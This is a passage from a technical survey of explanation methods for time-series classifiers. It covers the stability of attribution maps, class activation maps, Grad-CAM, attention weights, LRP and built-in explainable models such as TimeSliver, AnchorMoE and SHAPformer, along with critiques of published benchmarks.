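The way a method fills in hidden values can also make it less stable. *DynSHAP* (2026) explains predictions from patient records that grow over time. It has a marginal version and a conditional one, which fits regressions to predict the hidden values. On two of three datasets, the conditional version did worse on a relative measure of stability, whose median logarithm was about three times as high as for the marginal version. The fitted regressions are a likely cause, because they add variation of their own.

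### Shifting the input in time

A classifier that averages over time gives the same answer if a heartbeat arrives half a second later, and a good map should move with the heartbeat. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, measure this with an equivariance score:

equivariance(x) = average over all shifts g of cos( E(g x), g E(x) )

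Here g x is the shifted series, g E(x) is the original map shifted by the same amount, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional. The test used 1,000 ECGs and a convolutional network whose output stays exactly the same when the series is shifted and the steps pushed off one end re-enter at the other.

Gradient-based and perturbation-based methods can provably be perfectly equivariant, meaning that their scores shift along with the series, if shifting leaves the baseline unchanged. A flat line meets this condition. GradientSHAP's random baselines do not, and its maps were not equivariant when tested. The average training series also fails the condition unless it is flat. Shapley values for fixed windows have a similar problem, since a spike inside one window may straddle two after a shift, which splits the credit between them.

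Crabbé and van der Schaar also replaced the network's averaging with a layer that treats each position separately, and trained it on shifted copies of the data. Shifts then had almost no effect on the predictions, but the maps were far from equivariant. This is possible because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes. Users therefore can't infer that a classifier's maps are steady from the steadiness of its predictions.

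### Working on some series but not others

*Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) uses "robustness" differently, to mean whether a method finds the relevant parts in nearly every series or only in some. In its example, corrupting the 15% of points that DeepSHAP ranked highest lowered the classifier's score by 66% on average, which looked good. But of the four series shown, two had large drops and two had almost none.

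They measured this by the skewness of the drops, which is strongly negative when most series have large drops and a few have small ones. They tested the six methods from Turbé's earlier benchmark on a synthetic dataset and 20 public ones. DeepSHAP's drops were the most even for convolutional networks, and Shapley sampling's were the most even for LSTMs and transformers. KernelSHAP had the lowest average drop on every dataset.

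In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues trained new networks on the synthetic data with three levels of added noise, the strongest with a tenth of the signal's power. The table averages the skewness measure over the clean data and the three noisy versions, rescaled so that the best of the six methods gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

| | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | DeepSHAP | GradientSHAP | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling |
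|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| LSTM | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.93 |

Shapley sampling still ranked first on noisy data. But each noise level used separate networks, so the experiment doesn't measure how much noise changes the map of a given series.

The other measure, kurtosis, is high when the drops cluster tightly around one value. KernelSHAP had the highest kurtosis scores for the convolutional network (0.97) and the LSTM (0.99) because it failed consistently, with nearly all its drops close to zero.

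### Retraining the classifier

Two networks trained from different seeds can be equally accurate and still rely on different evidence. If an ECG contains ten similar abnormal beats, one network may respond mainly to the early beats and another to the late ones, so faithful maps of the two networks should differ. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) varies the training seed and the explanation seed separately, because only the variation caused by the explanation seed is certain to be noise.

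*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared how retraining the model and rerunning the explanation method affect importance scores, using models of student behaviour in four courses. It trained a model with five seeds, then kept one model fixed and reran the explanation method with five seeds, for the same 100 students per course. Retraining changed the scores far more than rerunning did, and on two courses rerunning changed almost nothing. The explanation method searched for small input changes that alter the prediction, so the relative size of the two effects may differ for SHAP or RISE.

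*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable under retraining and complete (ordering every pair of features) all at once. Its experiment compares SHAP values on a fixed test set across 50 models trained on the same tabular data with different seeds. The order was unstable for 23% of the feature pairs, and the least stable pair changed order about half the time. Neighbouring time steps are usually correlated, so this instability should be common in time series. Scoring windows instead of single steps gives up completeness, because the steps within a window are no longer ranked, but it doesn't help with the ten heartbeats, which lie in different windows.

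Agreement between the maps of retrained models is not always a good sign. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) explained a set of models with nearly equal performance and found that LIME's explanations varied much less from model to model than SHAP's. LIME could be less noisy, or it could miss real differences between the models.

### Switching to another method

How much two methods agree depends on the measure. In the four-cell example, the Shapley values are (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0), DeepLIFT's scores are (1.33, 0.67, 0.5, 0) and RISE's are (1.75, 1.25, 1.25, 1.00):

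| Compared with the Shapley values | Cosine similarity | Spearman rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| RISE | 0.87 | 1.00 |

DeepLIFT is closer in size, but it ranks b above c, although their Shapley values are equal. RISE has the same ranking but gives the irrelevant cell a large score. *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026), a study of multi-year field trials, likewise treats cosine similarity, rank correlation, overlap of the top five features and agreement in sign as measures of different things.

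Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, since they may use different baselines or define a contribution differently. So a user who tries several methods and reports the most plausible map is choosing the explanation.

### Whether stability is a virtue

A map that gives every input the same scores is perfectly stable but explains nothing. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) defines a reliability index of 1 / (1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the map, and tests it on such a constant map. The constant map scored 1 on the index for consecutive inputs, but the features it selected were useless for prediction (R² of about 0). Gradient times input scored only 0.21, but its features gave an R² of 0.87.

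Real methods can also be stable but unhelpful. In Rezaei and Liu's tests on FordA with InceptionTime, DeepLIFT's map changed by 10.2 under noise and KernelSHAP's by 93.6. But zeroing the points DeepLIFT marked flipped no predictions, while zeroing those KernelSHAP marked flipped 43%. A flip rate of exactly zero may come from an implementation fault, which a stability score would not have revealed.

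A faithful map also has to change when the classifier's output does. If n scores add up to f(x) − f(x⁰) and noise changes f(x) by Δ, the scores must change by Δ in total, so the distance between the two maps is at least |Δ| / √n. If a classifier jumps from 0 to 1 when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, a map that stayed the same would be false. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* raises the related objection that forcing maps to be stable makes them insensitive to small changes that alter the prediction.

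Instability is clearly a fault when the output and the reasons for it have barely changed. In the earlier max-pooling example, noise that swaps the responses to two similar heartbeats leaves the maximum unchanged. Each beat's Shapley value shifts by only 0.1, but Captum's DeepLIFT moves all the credit from one beat to the other.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes a more favourable view, arguing that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. This is a reasonable basis for rejecting maps, because if a map changes when only the random seed does, most of its detail can't be trusted. But stability is much weaker evidence that a map is faithful, because systematic errors are stable too. In one example from Höllig and colleagues, a map stayed identical under noise but missed the planted pattern. A gradient map changed but matched the pattern better,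 and they preferred it.

*Meta-evaluating stability measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tested stability measures by replacing image explanations with random noise, which should score as very unstable. Maximum sensitivity was 0.011 and average sensitivity 0.010, where 0 is perfect stability, so both measures rated the noise as almost perfectly stable. The paper attributes this to the measures comparing explanations only within a small neighbourhood. Scaling may also be a cause. Two independent noise maps with a standard deviation of 1 differ by about 1.4 at a typical pixel, so the distance between them should be far above 0.011 unless the software divided it by something large, such as the number of pixels.

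The problem remained unsolved in 2026. In their September study of bird outlines, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues review several such tests of evaluation measures and conclude that many widely used measures are unreliable and behave differently from one experiment to the next. Combining stability and faithfulness in one number doesn't solve the problem either. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) computes a trust score as a weighted average of the two. Its stability measure is undefined for a map of all zeros, so the paper adds a tiny constant to every entry, making the map uniform. If the explanation method also returns all zeros for the noisy copies of the input, the map counts as perfectly stable and, with equal weights, gets a trust score of at least 0.5.

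## Architecture-specific explanations and how the general methods compare

Some explanations use numbers that a classifier already computes to make its prediction. They take little extra computation and describe the network's own calculations, but each works for only one kind of model.

### Class activation maps

A typical convolutional network for time series ends in three steps. Its last convolutional layer produces one series per filter, known as a feature map. Global average pooling reduces each feature map to its average over time. A linear layer then multiplies each average by a class weight and adds up the products. Let A(m, t) be the value of feature map m at position t, n the number of positions, and w(m, c) the weight that connects map m to class c. Apart from a constant, the score for class c before the softmax is

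z(c) = Σₘ w(m, c) × (1/n) Σₜ A(m, t)

As Boniol, Meftah and colleagues (2022) explain in *dCAM*, the two sums can swap places because the weight does not depend on t. The score is then the average over time of

CAM(c, t) = Σₘ w(m, c) × A(m, t)

This series is the class activation map (CAM). Suppose one feature map is (0, 3, 1) with a class weight of 2, and another is (1, 0, 1) with a weight of −1. The CAM is then (−1, 6, 1), and its average is 2, which equals the class score of 2 × 4/3 − 2/3. Like SHAP values, CAM scores therefore have signs and add up, but their reference point is filters that output zero instead of a baseline series. To compare the input with a baseline, a user can subtract the baseline's map.

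The swap works only if a linear layer directly follows the average pooling. If the feature maps pass through an LSTM or several nonlinear layers instead, no fixed weight connects a map to a class.

Each position in the last feature map also depends on many input steps. The standard ResNet for time series has three blocks, each with filters of 8, 5 and 3 steps, so every position depends on 40 input steps. In InceptionTime, which stacks six layers with filters of up to 40 steps, a position can depend on 235 steps, nearly half of a FordA series. A peak in the map therefore shows only roughly where the evidence is, and stretching the map to the length of the input adds no precision.

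CAM cannot show which channel mattered. A filter in the first layer multiplies a window of all the channels by its weights and adds the results into one number, so the feature maps already mix the channels. Boniol and colleagues show maps for two badminton strokes recorded on six motion channels, and CAM marks the same stretch of time on all six. In the four-cell example, a and c would always get the same score, because they share a window.

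### dCAM: shuffling the channels

One way to separate the channels is to slide every filter along one channel at a time, which gives a map for each channel. But the network then combines the channels only in the final sum, so it cannot learn a rule that depends on two channels together, such as "heart rate and temperature are both high".

Boniol and colleagues keep filters that cover all the channels and change the input instead. They arrange the D channels into a block of D rows, each of which holds all the channels in a different cyclic order. The position of a channel within a row determines which filter weights it meets. After training, *dCAM* explains a series as follows:

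1. Shuffle the channels and build the block.
2. Compute a class activation map for every row.
3. Sort the results by channel and by the position that the channel had in the row.
4. Repeat for k random shuffles and average.
5. Use the average to filter out uninformative time steps, and the variance across positions to filter out uninformative channels.

Moving a channel to another position changes the activations if the network responds to that channel, but changes them only slightly if the channel holds only noise.

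dCAM usually uses at most k = 200 shuffles. For a twelve-lead ECG with 1,000 steps, each shuffle requires running the network on a block of 12 × 12 × 1,000 = 144,000 values. The network must also have been trained on such blocks, so dCAM cannot explain an ordinary ResNet that a hospital already uses. According to *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, dCAM is also not the best choice when a single channel is enough to identify the class.

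### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced for images in 2017, removes the need for average pooling by using gradients as the weights:

α(m, c) = (1/n) Σₜ ∂z(c) / ∂A(m, t)

Grad-CAM(c, t) = max(0, Σₘ α(m, c) × A(m, t))

In a network with average pooling, every derivative equals w(m, c) / n, so Grad-CAM is the class activation map divided by n, with the negative values set to zero. The earlier example becomes (0, 2, 0.33). Without the negative values, the map no longer adds up to the score and cannot show evidence against the class.

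Grad-CAM can explain any network with a convolutional layer, including networks whose convolutional layers feed an LSTM. However, because it averages the gradient over time, it can miss a filter that affects the prediction. Suppose the later layers subtract a filter's activity in the second half of a recording from its activity in the first half. The gradient is then positive for half the positions and equally negative for the other half, so the filter's weight α is zero and the filter contributes nothing to the map. Like CAM, Grad-CAM cannot separate channels that the first layer has mixed.

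### Attention weights

Attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so it is tempting to read them as importance scores. Hsieh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Multivariate Time Series Classification*, designed a classifier called LAXCAT for this purpose. It gives every channel its own convolutional filters, which turn each time interval t of channel i into a vector c(i, t). One attention module assigns each channel a weight α(i, t) within an interval, and another assigns each interval a weight β(t). The classifier then uses the summary vector

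z = Σₜ Σᵢ β(t) × α(i, t) × c(i, t)

The product β(t) × α(i, t) is a weight for one cell. LAXCAT extracts the vectors separately for each channel and interval, so this weight applies to an identifiable part of the input. In an ordinary transformer, the first layer already mixes the positions, so a weight in a later layer applies to a mixture of them.

Even LAXCAT's attention weights do not measure how much each cell contributes to the class score. If the score is linear in z with coefficients v, a cell contributes β(t) × α(i, t) × (v · c(i, t)), where β(t) × α(i, t) is its attention weight. A cell with an attention weight of 0.9 and a v · c of 0.1 adds 0.09, while a cell with an attention weight of 0.1 and a v · c of 5 adds 0.5. The second cell contributes more than five times as much with a ninth of the attention weight. Attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot separate evidence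 for a class from evidence against it.

The dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions began with text classifiers. In *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that changing a trained model's attention weights by hand is too easy a test, because the rest of the model had learned to work with the original weights. They argued that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation.

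*TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a transformer's attention weights found planted time steps in four synthetic datasets. The weights did almost no better than a random map, with AUPRC scores of 0.35, 0.24, 0.23 and 0.08 against 0.35, 0.23, 0.22 and 0.08. Grad-SAM, which multiplies the attention weights by their gradients, reached 0.67, 0.61, 0.61 and 0.54. Unlike the weights alone, the gradients measure how much the output depends on the attended value. But on three real datasets, Grad-SAM did no better than random on two and only slightly better on the third.

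### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and passes it back through the network as "relevance". Each neuron j shares its relevance R(j) among its inputs in proportion to what they sent it:

R(i) = Σⱼ [ a(i) × w(i, j) / (Σₖ a(k) × w(k, j) + ε) ] × R(j)

Here a(i) is the activation of input i, w(i, j) is its weight, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Unlike DeepLIFT, this rule needs no baseline.

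Whether the scores add up to the correct total depends on how the rule treats constants. In the four-cell example, the hidden unit has a relevance of 2, and its inputs are 2 from a, 1 from b and −1 from its constant. If the rule assigns a share of the relevance to the constant, a gets 2, b gets 1 and c gets 0.5, for a total of 3.5, the same as gradient times input. If the rule leaves the constant out, a gets 1.33 and b gets 0.67, the same as DeepLIFT with a baseline of zeros, and with c's 0.5 the total is the correct 2.5.

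Recurrent networks and transformers need extra rules for products. For LSTMs, Leila Arras and colleagues proposed in 2017 giving all the relevance of a product to the signal and none to the gate. In the earlier example, where the gate opens to 0.9 while the signal goes to 1, this rule gives the signal the whole 0.9, whereas the Shapley rule gives 0.55 to the signal and 0.35 to the gate. Both rules give the correct total. But if an early warning in the series matters only because it opens the gate, the LSTM rule gives it no credit for doing so.

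In transformers, a common shortcut treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the values, so the explanation doesn't show why the model attended where it did. AttnLRP (2024) also passes relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys.

LRP needs one forward and one backward pass and gives each channel its own scores. In the spoken-digit tests of Brüsch and colleagues, neither LRP nor Integrated Gradients consistently outperformed the other.

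### Reading MiniRocket's weights

MiniRocket has no layers for relevance to travel through, yet its linear classifier permits the same swap as CAM. Write I(j, t) = 1 if filter j exceeds its threshold at position t, and 0 otherwise, so that feature j is the average of I(j, t) over time. Apart from a constant, the class score is

Σⱼ w(j) × (1/n) Σₜ I(j, t) = (1/n) Σₜ [ Σⱼ w(j) × I(j, t) ]

The bracket is a class activation map with zeros and ones in place of feature maps. Computing it takes a single run, and its values can be positive or negative and average to the class score. Software often rescales the features before fitting the classifier, which changes only the weights and the constant.

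The map also has CAM's limits. MiniRocket can stretch a filter so that its nine weights lie far apart, so a position in the map may depend on time steps from much of the series. The multichannel version mixes several randomly chosen channels by adding them up before it applies the threshold. MultiRocket also uses features that are not sums over positions, such as the longest unbroken run above the threshold. The comparisons below explain ROCKET and MiniRocket without using their internals, mostly with SHAP.

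### TimeSliver

Other researchers design the whole classifier so that its prediction splits into parts. TimeSliver, which Pandey and colleagues published in January 2026, describes every short segment of a series in two ways. A convolutional layer turns segment k into a vector of learned features Q(k, j). Separately, the model sorts the raw values of each channel into bins, such as "low" or "high", and records how often each bin i occurs in the segment, Z(k, i). It multiplies the two and adds up the segments:

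P(i, j) = Σₖ Z(k, i) × Q(k, j)

A linear layer computes the class scores from P, so segment k's exact contribution to a class score is the sum of g(i, j) × Z(k, i) × Q(k, j) over all i and j, where g(i, j) is the class's weight for P(i, j).

TimeSliver's published scores differ from the exact contributions. For every entry of P, it divides each segment's part by the largest part from any segment, so that large values do not dominate. The scores are therefore no longer additive, and the ranking of segments can change. Suppose three segments contribute 10, 5 and 0 to one entry and 0, 0.1 and 0.1 to another, and both entries have a weight of 1. The exact contributions are 10, 5.1 and 0.1, but TimeSliver's scores are 1, 1.5 and 1. The third segment ties with the first although its exact contribution is a hundredth as large. TimeSliver scores positive and negative evidence separately and gives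 one score per time step, not per channel.

Pandey and colleagues compared TimeSliver with twelve other methods. The table gives the AUPRC on three synthetic datasets. For three real datasets, it gives the area under the accuracy curve when they retrained networks on only the highest-ranked steps. Higher is better for both measures.

| | FreqSum | SeqComb, multichannel | LowVar | Animal sounds | Sleep stages | FordA |
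|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 73.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 69.8 | 67.2 | 81.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 72.3 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 63.4 | 80.4 | 93.1 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 70.6 | 65.3 | 85.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 63.7 | 83.2 | 93.7 |
| TimeSliver | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 74.3 | 84.0 | 93.9 |

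TimeSliver's lead is large on the synthetic data and small on the real data. On sleep stages, it beats Integrated Gradients by 0.8, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9. The other methods in the table explained a convolutional network, so TimeSliver's better score could come from a better map or from a network that relies more on the planted steps. Retraining, as in ROAR, measures which steps are informative for new networks, not which steps the explained network used.

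KernelSHAP's scores on the synthetic data are close to random, as they would be with too few samples. In the real-data results, LIME's two FordA figures match KernelSHAP's two sleep-stage figures, including the standard deviations, which appears to be a copying error.

An ablation by Pandey and colleagues supports the design more directly. Replacing the bin counts with a projection of the raw values left accuracy on the synthetic data unchanged but lowered AUPRC by 17% on average. Equally accurate models can therefore differ substantially in how well their built-in scores locate the evidence. TimeSliver gave up little accuracy for its directness. Over 26 benchmark datasets, it averaged 75.6%, compared with 74.3% for InceptionTime and 70.2% for ROCKET.

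### AnchorMoE

AnchorMoE, from June 2026, keeps the additivity that TimeSliver's scores give up. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorMoE*, cut a series into patches that each cover all the channels. The model describes each patch by its shape, its frequencies and its similarity to the rest of the series. A router sends the patch to a few small networks, called experts, whose outputs form a class score ℓ(p, c) for patch p. The prediction is a weighted sum:

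u(c) = Σₚ π(p) × ℓ(p, c)

The weights π(p) sum to 1 and depend on the reliability the experts assign to each patch. A patch's contribution is π(p) × ℓ(p, c), which the model already computes when it makes the prediction.

These contributions add up exactly to the model's score, but they do not give the effect of hiding a patch, because hiding one patch raises the weights of the others. Suppose two patches have class scores of 4 and 2 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2. They contribute 3.2 and 0.4, for a total of 3.6. If the second patch is hidden, the first gets a weight of 1 and the total rises to 4. The second patch therefore has a positive contribution even though the score is higher without it. The Shapley values, with an empty series scoring zero, are 2.8 and 0.8, which also add up to 3.6 but divide it differently.

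Xie and colleagues tested the maps on four synthetic datasets with four channels and 128 steps. The scores are AUPRC:

| | One pattern, plus an offset | Two patterns, plus an offset | Two patterns, one distractor | Two patterns, three distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.199 | 0.389 | 0.392 | 0.396 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.165 | 0.348 | 0.573 | 0.552 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.241 | 0.457 | 0.676 | 0.626 |
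| Integrated Gradients | 0.256 | 0.458 | 0.734 | 0.657 |
| FIT | 0.353 | 0.510 | 0.578 | 0.589 |
| AnchorMoE | 0.584 | 0.643 | 0.799 | 0.746 |

AnchorMoE's lead is largest in the first two columns, where one channel carries a weak offset that also differs between the classes. The ground truth does not mark this offset, so a map that correctly showed a classifier using it would score lower. When the distractors carry no class information, the lead over Integrated Gradients falls to between 0.065 and 0.089.

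The DeepLIFT row is not a fair test of the method. Its results, including the standard deviations, match those of gradient times input to the third decimal on every measure for all eleven datasets in the study. DeepLIFT's own rules evidently had no effect, possibly because the software did not recognise the network's activations.

On seven real datasets, AnchorMoE had the widest gap between the results of removing the most relevant steps first and removing the least relevant first. Its advantage was less clear when Xie and colleagues retrained a classifier on only the top 20% of steps. In that test, FIT did better than AnchorMoE on heartbeat sounds (0.777 against 0.729), TimeX did better than AnchorMoE on gestures (0.852 against 0.837), and FIT and AnchorMoE were almost level on two other datasets.

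AnchorMoE had the best average classification rank among ten models on 18 datasets, although MiniRocket beat it on insect sounds. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that its additive form makes interactions between several segments harder to capture.

### SHAPformer

SHAPformer combines the two approaches by building a network for which exact Shapley values are practical to compute. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues published it in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (*Nature Communications*, May 2026). It predicts hourly electricity load or prices for the next week, so none of its results are about classification.

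The players are the seven past days of the series and one group for each additional variable, such as temperature. To hide a group, the model sets the corresponding attention scores to minus infinity. The softmax turns these into weights of exactly zero, so no substitute values are needed. During training, Hertel and colleagues hide each group at random half the time, which teaches the model to forecast from any subset. With 13 groups, the method evaluates all 2¹³ = 8,192 coalitions.

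| | Seconds per explanation, electricity load | Seconds per explanation, synthetic data | Error of the explanations, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 137 | 252 | 0.063 |
| Permutation sampling | 484 | 1,124 | 0.056 |
| WindowSHAP | 3.5 | 7.8 | 0.049 |
| SHAPformer | 0.6 | 21.9 | 0.016 |

SHAPformer was slower than WindowSHAP on the synthetic data, because the 14 groups in those data double the number of coalitions and the data needed a larger model. SHAPformer also took longer to train than an ordinary transformer, at 3.5 hours against 0.26 for the load data, and its forecast error was about 1% higher.

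The error column favours SHAPformer because the reference values come from the process that generated the data. The other three methods explained an ordinary transformer. If that model learned to rely on different inputs, a correct explanation of it would count as an error. On the load data, SHAPformer's average importance scores varied by 1.6 percentage points between training runs, compared with 0.4 to 0.75 for the other three methods.

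Hertel and colleagues argue that their explanations are true to both the model and the data, because a model trained on subsets of the inputs learns to use any of several correlated inputs and so shares the credit among them. If two readings always agree, for example, such a model has to predict from either one alone, and each gets half the credit. But given a complete input, the same model might use only the first reading. The claim therefore holds for the model's behaviour on partly hidden inputs, whereas forecasting uses complete ones.

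In *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining*, Cheng, Xing and colleagues (2025) train a transformer to output its prediction and Shapley-based scores in a single pass. They report competitive classification and regression results on eight public datasets, and explanations similar to those computed separately.

### SHAP against dCAM

*timeXplain* compared its SHAP-based explanations with several classifier-specific ones in 2020. The 2023 study *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* used the *timeXplain* library to compare SHAP with dCAM. It applied SHAP to ROCKET and dCAM to dResNet, a ResNet that takes blocks of shuffled channels as input. dCAM could not explain ROCKET, which has no average pooling layer, and SHAP could not explain dResNet because the library handles only single-channel series. To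 apply SHAP to several channels, the researchers either joined the channels end to end or trained a separate ROCKET for each one.

On the three synthetic datasets with a planted box, dCAM's AUPRC was 0.63, 0.35 and 0.06. SHAP with one ROCKET per channel scored higher on all three, and SHAP with the channels joined scored higher on all but the Gaussian data. Much of dCAM's error came from imprecise maps on networks that were 82% to 100% accurate.

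The two real datasets record jumps (three acceleration channels) and a weightlifting exercise called the military press (the heights of eight joints). The study removed the parts that each map ranked highest and measured how much the accuracy of three other classifiers fell. It rescaled the results so that the best method scores 1 and the worst 0:

| | Jumps | Jumps: time to explain | Military press | Military press: time to explain |
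|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, channels joined | 1.00 | 7.15 hours | 1.00 | 24 hours |
| dCAM | 0.39 | 30 seconds | 0.33 | 15 minutes |
| SHAP, one ROCKET per channel | 0.05 | 7.5 hours | not tested | |
| Ridge weights | 0.00 | 0 seconds | 0.00 | 0 seconds |
| Random | 0.99 | 0 seconds | 0.07 | 0 seconds |

The jump results are of little use because a random map scored 0.99. On the military press, SHAP clearly scored best, but the test favoured it. One of the three classifiers used for evaluation was ROCKET, the model that SHAP had been used to explain, and all three took the channels joined end to end as input, as SHAP's classifier did.

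The ranking of the joints is more informative. Experts rank the elbows first, then the wrists, shoulders and hips, and ROCKET classifiers each trained on a single joint gave the same ranking. SHAP ranked the wrists first, then the elbows, shoulders and hips. dCAM ranked the hips first. This might be an error in dCAM, or dResNet might have relied on the hips. The study did not run a second explanation method on dResNet, so its results cannot distinguish these possibilities.

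Ridge weights came last on both datasets, although they were nearly perfect on the synthetic ones. The ridge classifier classified only 44% of the jumps and 61% of the exercises correctly. Its weights are easy to read, but they describe a poor model and give the same map for every recording.

### One method for several classifiers

The same group fixed part of this problem a year later. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods*, explained MiniRocket, ResNets and the transformer ConvTran. They ran Shapley sampling, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, and also ran DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients on the neural networks. dCAM could explain only dResNet. The data were jumps, the military press, ECGs and synthetic bursts.

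They found that methods that alter the input, such as SHAP and feature ablation, worked well across datasets and classifiers and did better than gradient-based ones. Dividing each channel into 5 to 20 equal chunks made these methods faster and more accurate, while chunks that covered all the channels at once gave poor results. Using the best-ranked methods to choose which channels to keep reduced the data and improved accuracy. Judging explanations by how well they select channels avoids some of the problems of removal tests, but it measures how important a channel is across a dataset, not whether the map of a single series is right.

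In *Choose Your Explanation* (2024), Felix Tempel and colleagues compared SHAP with Grad-CAM on networks that recognise activities from skeleton recordings. One of their two datasets concerned cerebral palsy. They judged the methods complementary because Grad-CAM is faster and maps where on the body the evidence lies, while SHAP scores each input feature, which lets a clinician separate the contribution of a joint's position from that of its speed.

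An explanation method that works on every classifier can be used to compare classifiers only if its maps differ when the classifiers rely on different parts of the input, such as different parts of a heartbeat. Huang and colleagues report that ShapeX's AUPRC on ECGs barely changed when they replaced the transformer with a convolutional network (0.720 against 0.723), while other methods' scores varied. They present this as robustness, but ShapeX learns its patterns from the labels, so part of its score would stay the same whichever network it explained.

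### Access, cost and coverage

The costs below are for one explanation.

| Method | What it needs | Model evaluations | Separate scores per channel | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | outputs | 500 for 20 windows at Captum's default | if each channel has its own players | any |
| KernelSHAP | outputs | 2,088 per background series for 20 windows at SHAP's default | if each channel has its own players | any |
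| RISE, TimeREISE | outputs | about 800 to 10,000 | if each channel has its own masks | any |
| DeepLIFT | all layers | 2 forward, 1 backward | yes | networks whose layers have rules |
| LRP | all layers | 1 forward, 1 backward | yes | networks whose layers have rules |
| CAM | last feature maps, class weights | 1 | no | convolutional networks with average pooling |
| Grad-CAM | feature maps, gradients | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | no, if filters mix channels | networks with convolutional layers |
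| dCAM | last feature maps, class weights | up to 200, on larger inputs | yes | networks trained on shuffled channels |
| Attention weights | attention layers | 1 | only in designs such as LAXCAT | networks with attention |
| MiniRocket weights | filters, class weights | 1 | no, if filters add channels | MiniRocket |
| TimeSliver, AnchorMoE | built in | 1 | no | only themselves |
| SHAPformer | built in | 8,192 for 13 groups | one score per added variable | only itself, for forecasting |

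CAM, the MiniRocket map and AnchorMoE's contributions give signed scores that add up, as SHAP and DeepLIFT do. SHAP adds a choice of what to compare the input with. A cardiologist can ask why an ECG scores higher than a typical healthy one, whereas CAM always compares the input with filter activations of zero. SHAP also measures the effect of changing parts of the input together, which the terms of a sum don't show.

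The internal methods avoid spliced inputs because they use only the classifier's response to the real series. Their main practical advantage is speed. A monitor that classifies a new window every second could show a class activation map with each alarm, but would have time to run SHAP only on the few alarms that someone later investigates. Running both methods on the same network would also provide the control that the 2023 study lacked. If the two place the evidence more than about 40 steps apart, which is the span that one position in the feature map covers, hiding each stretch in turn would test which one the network depends on.
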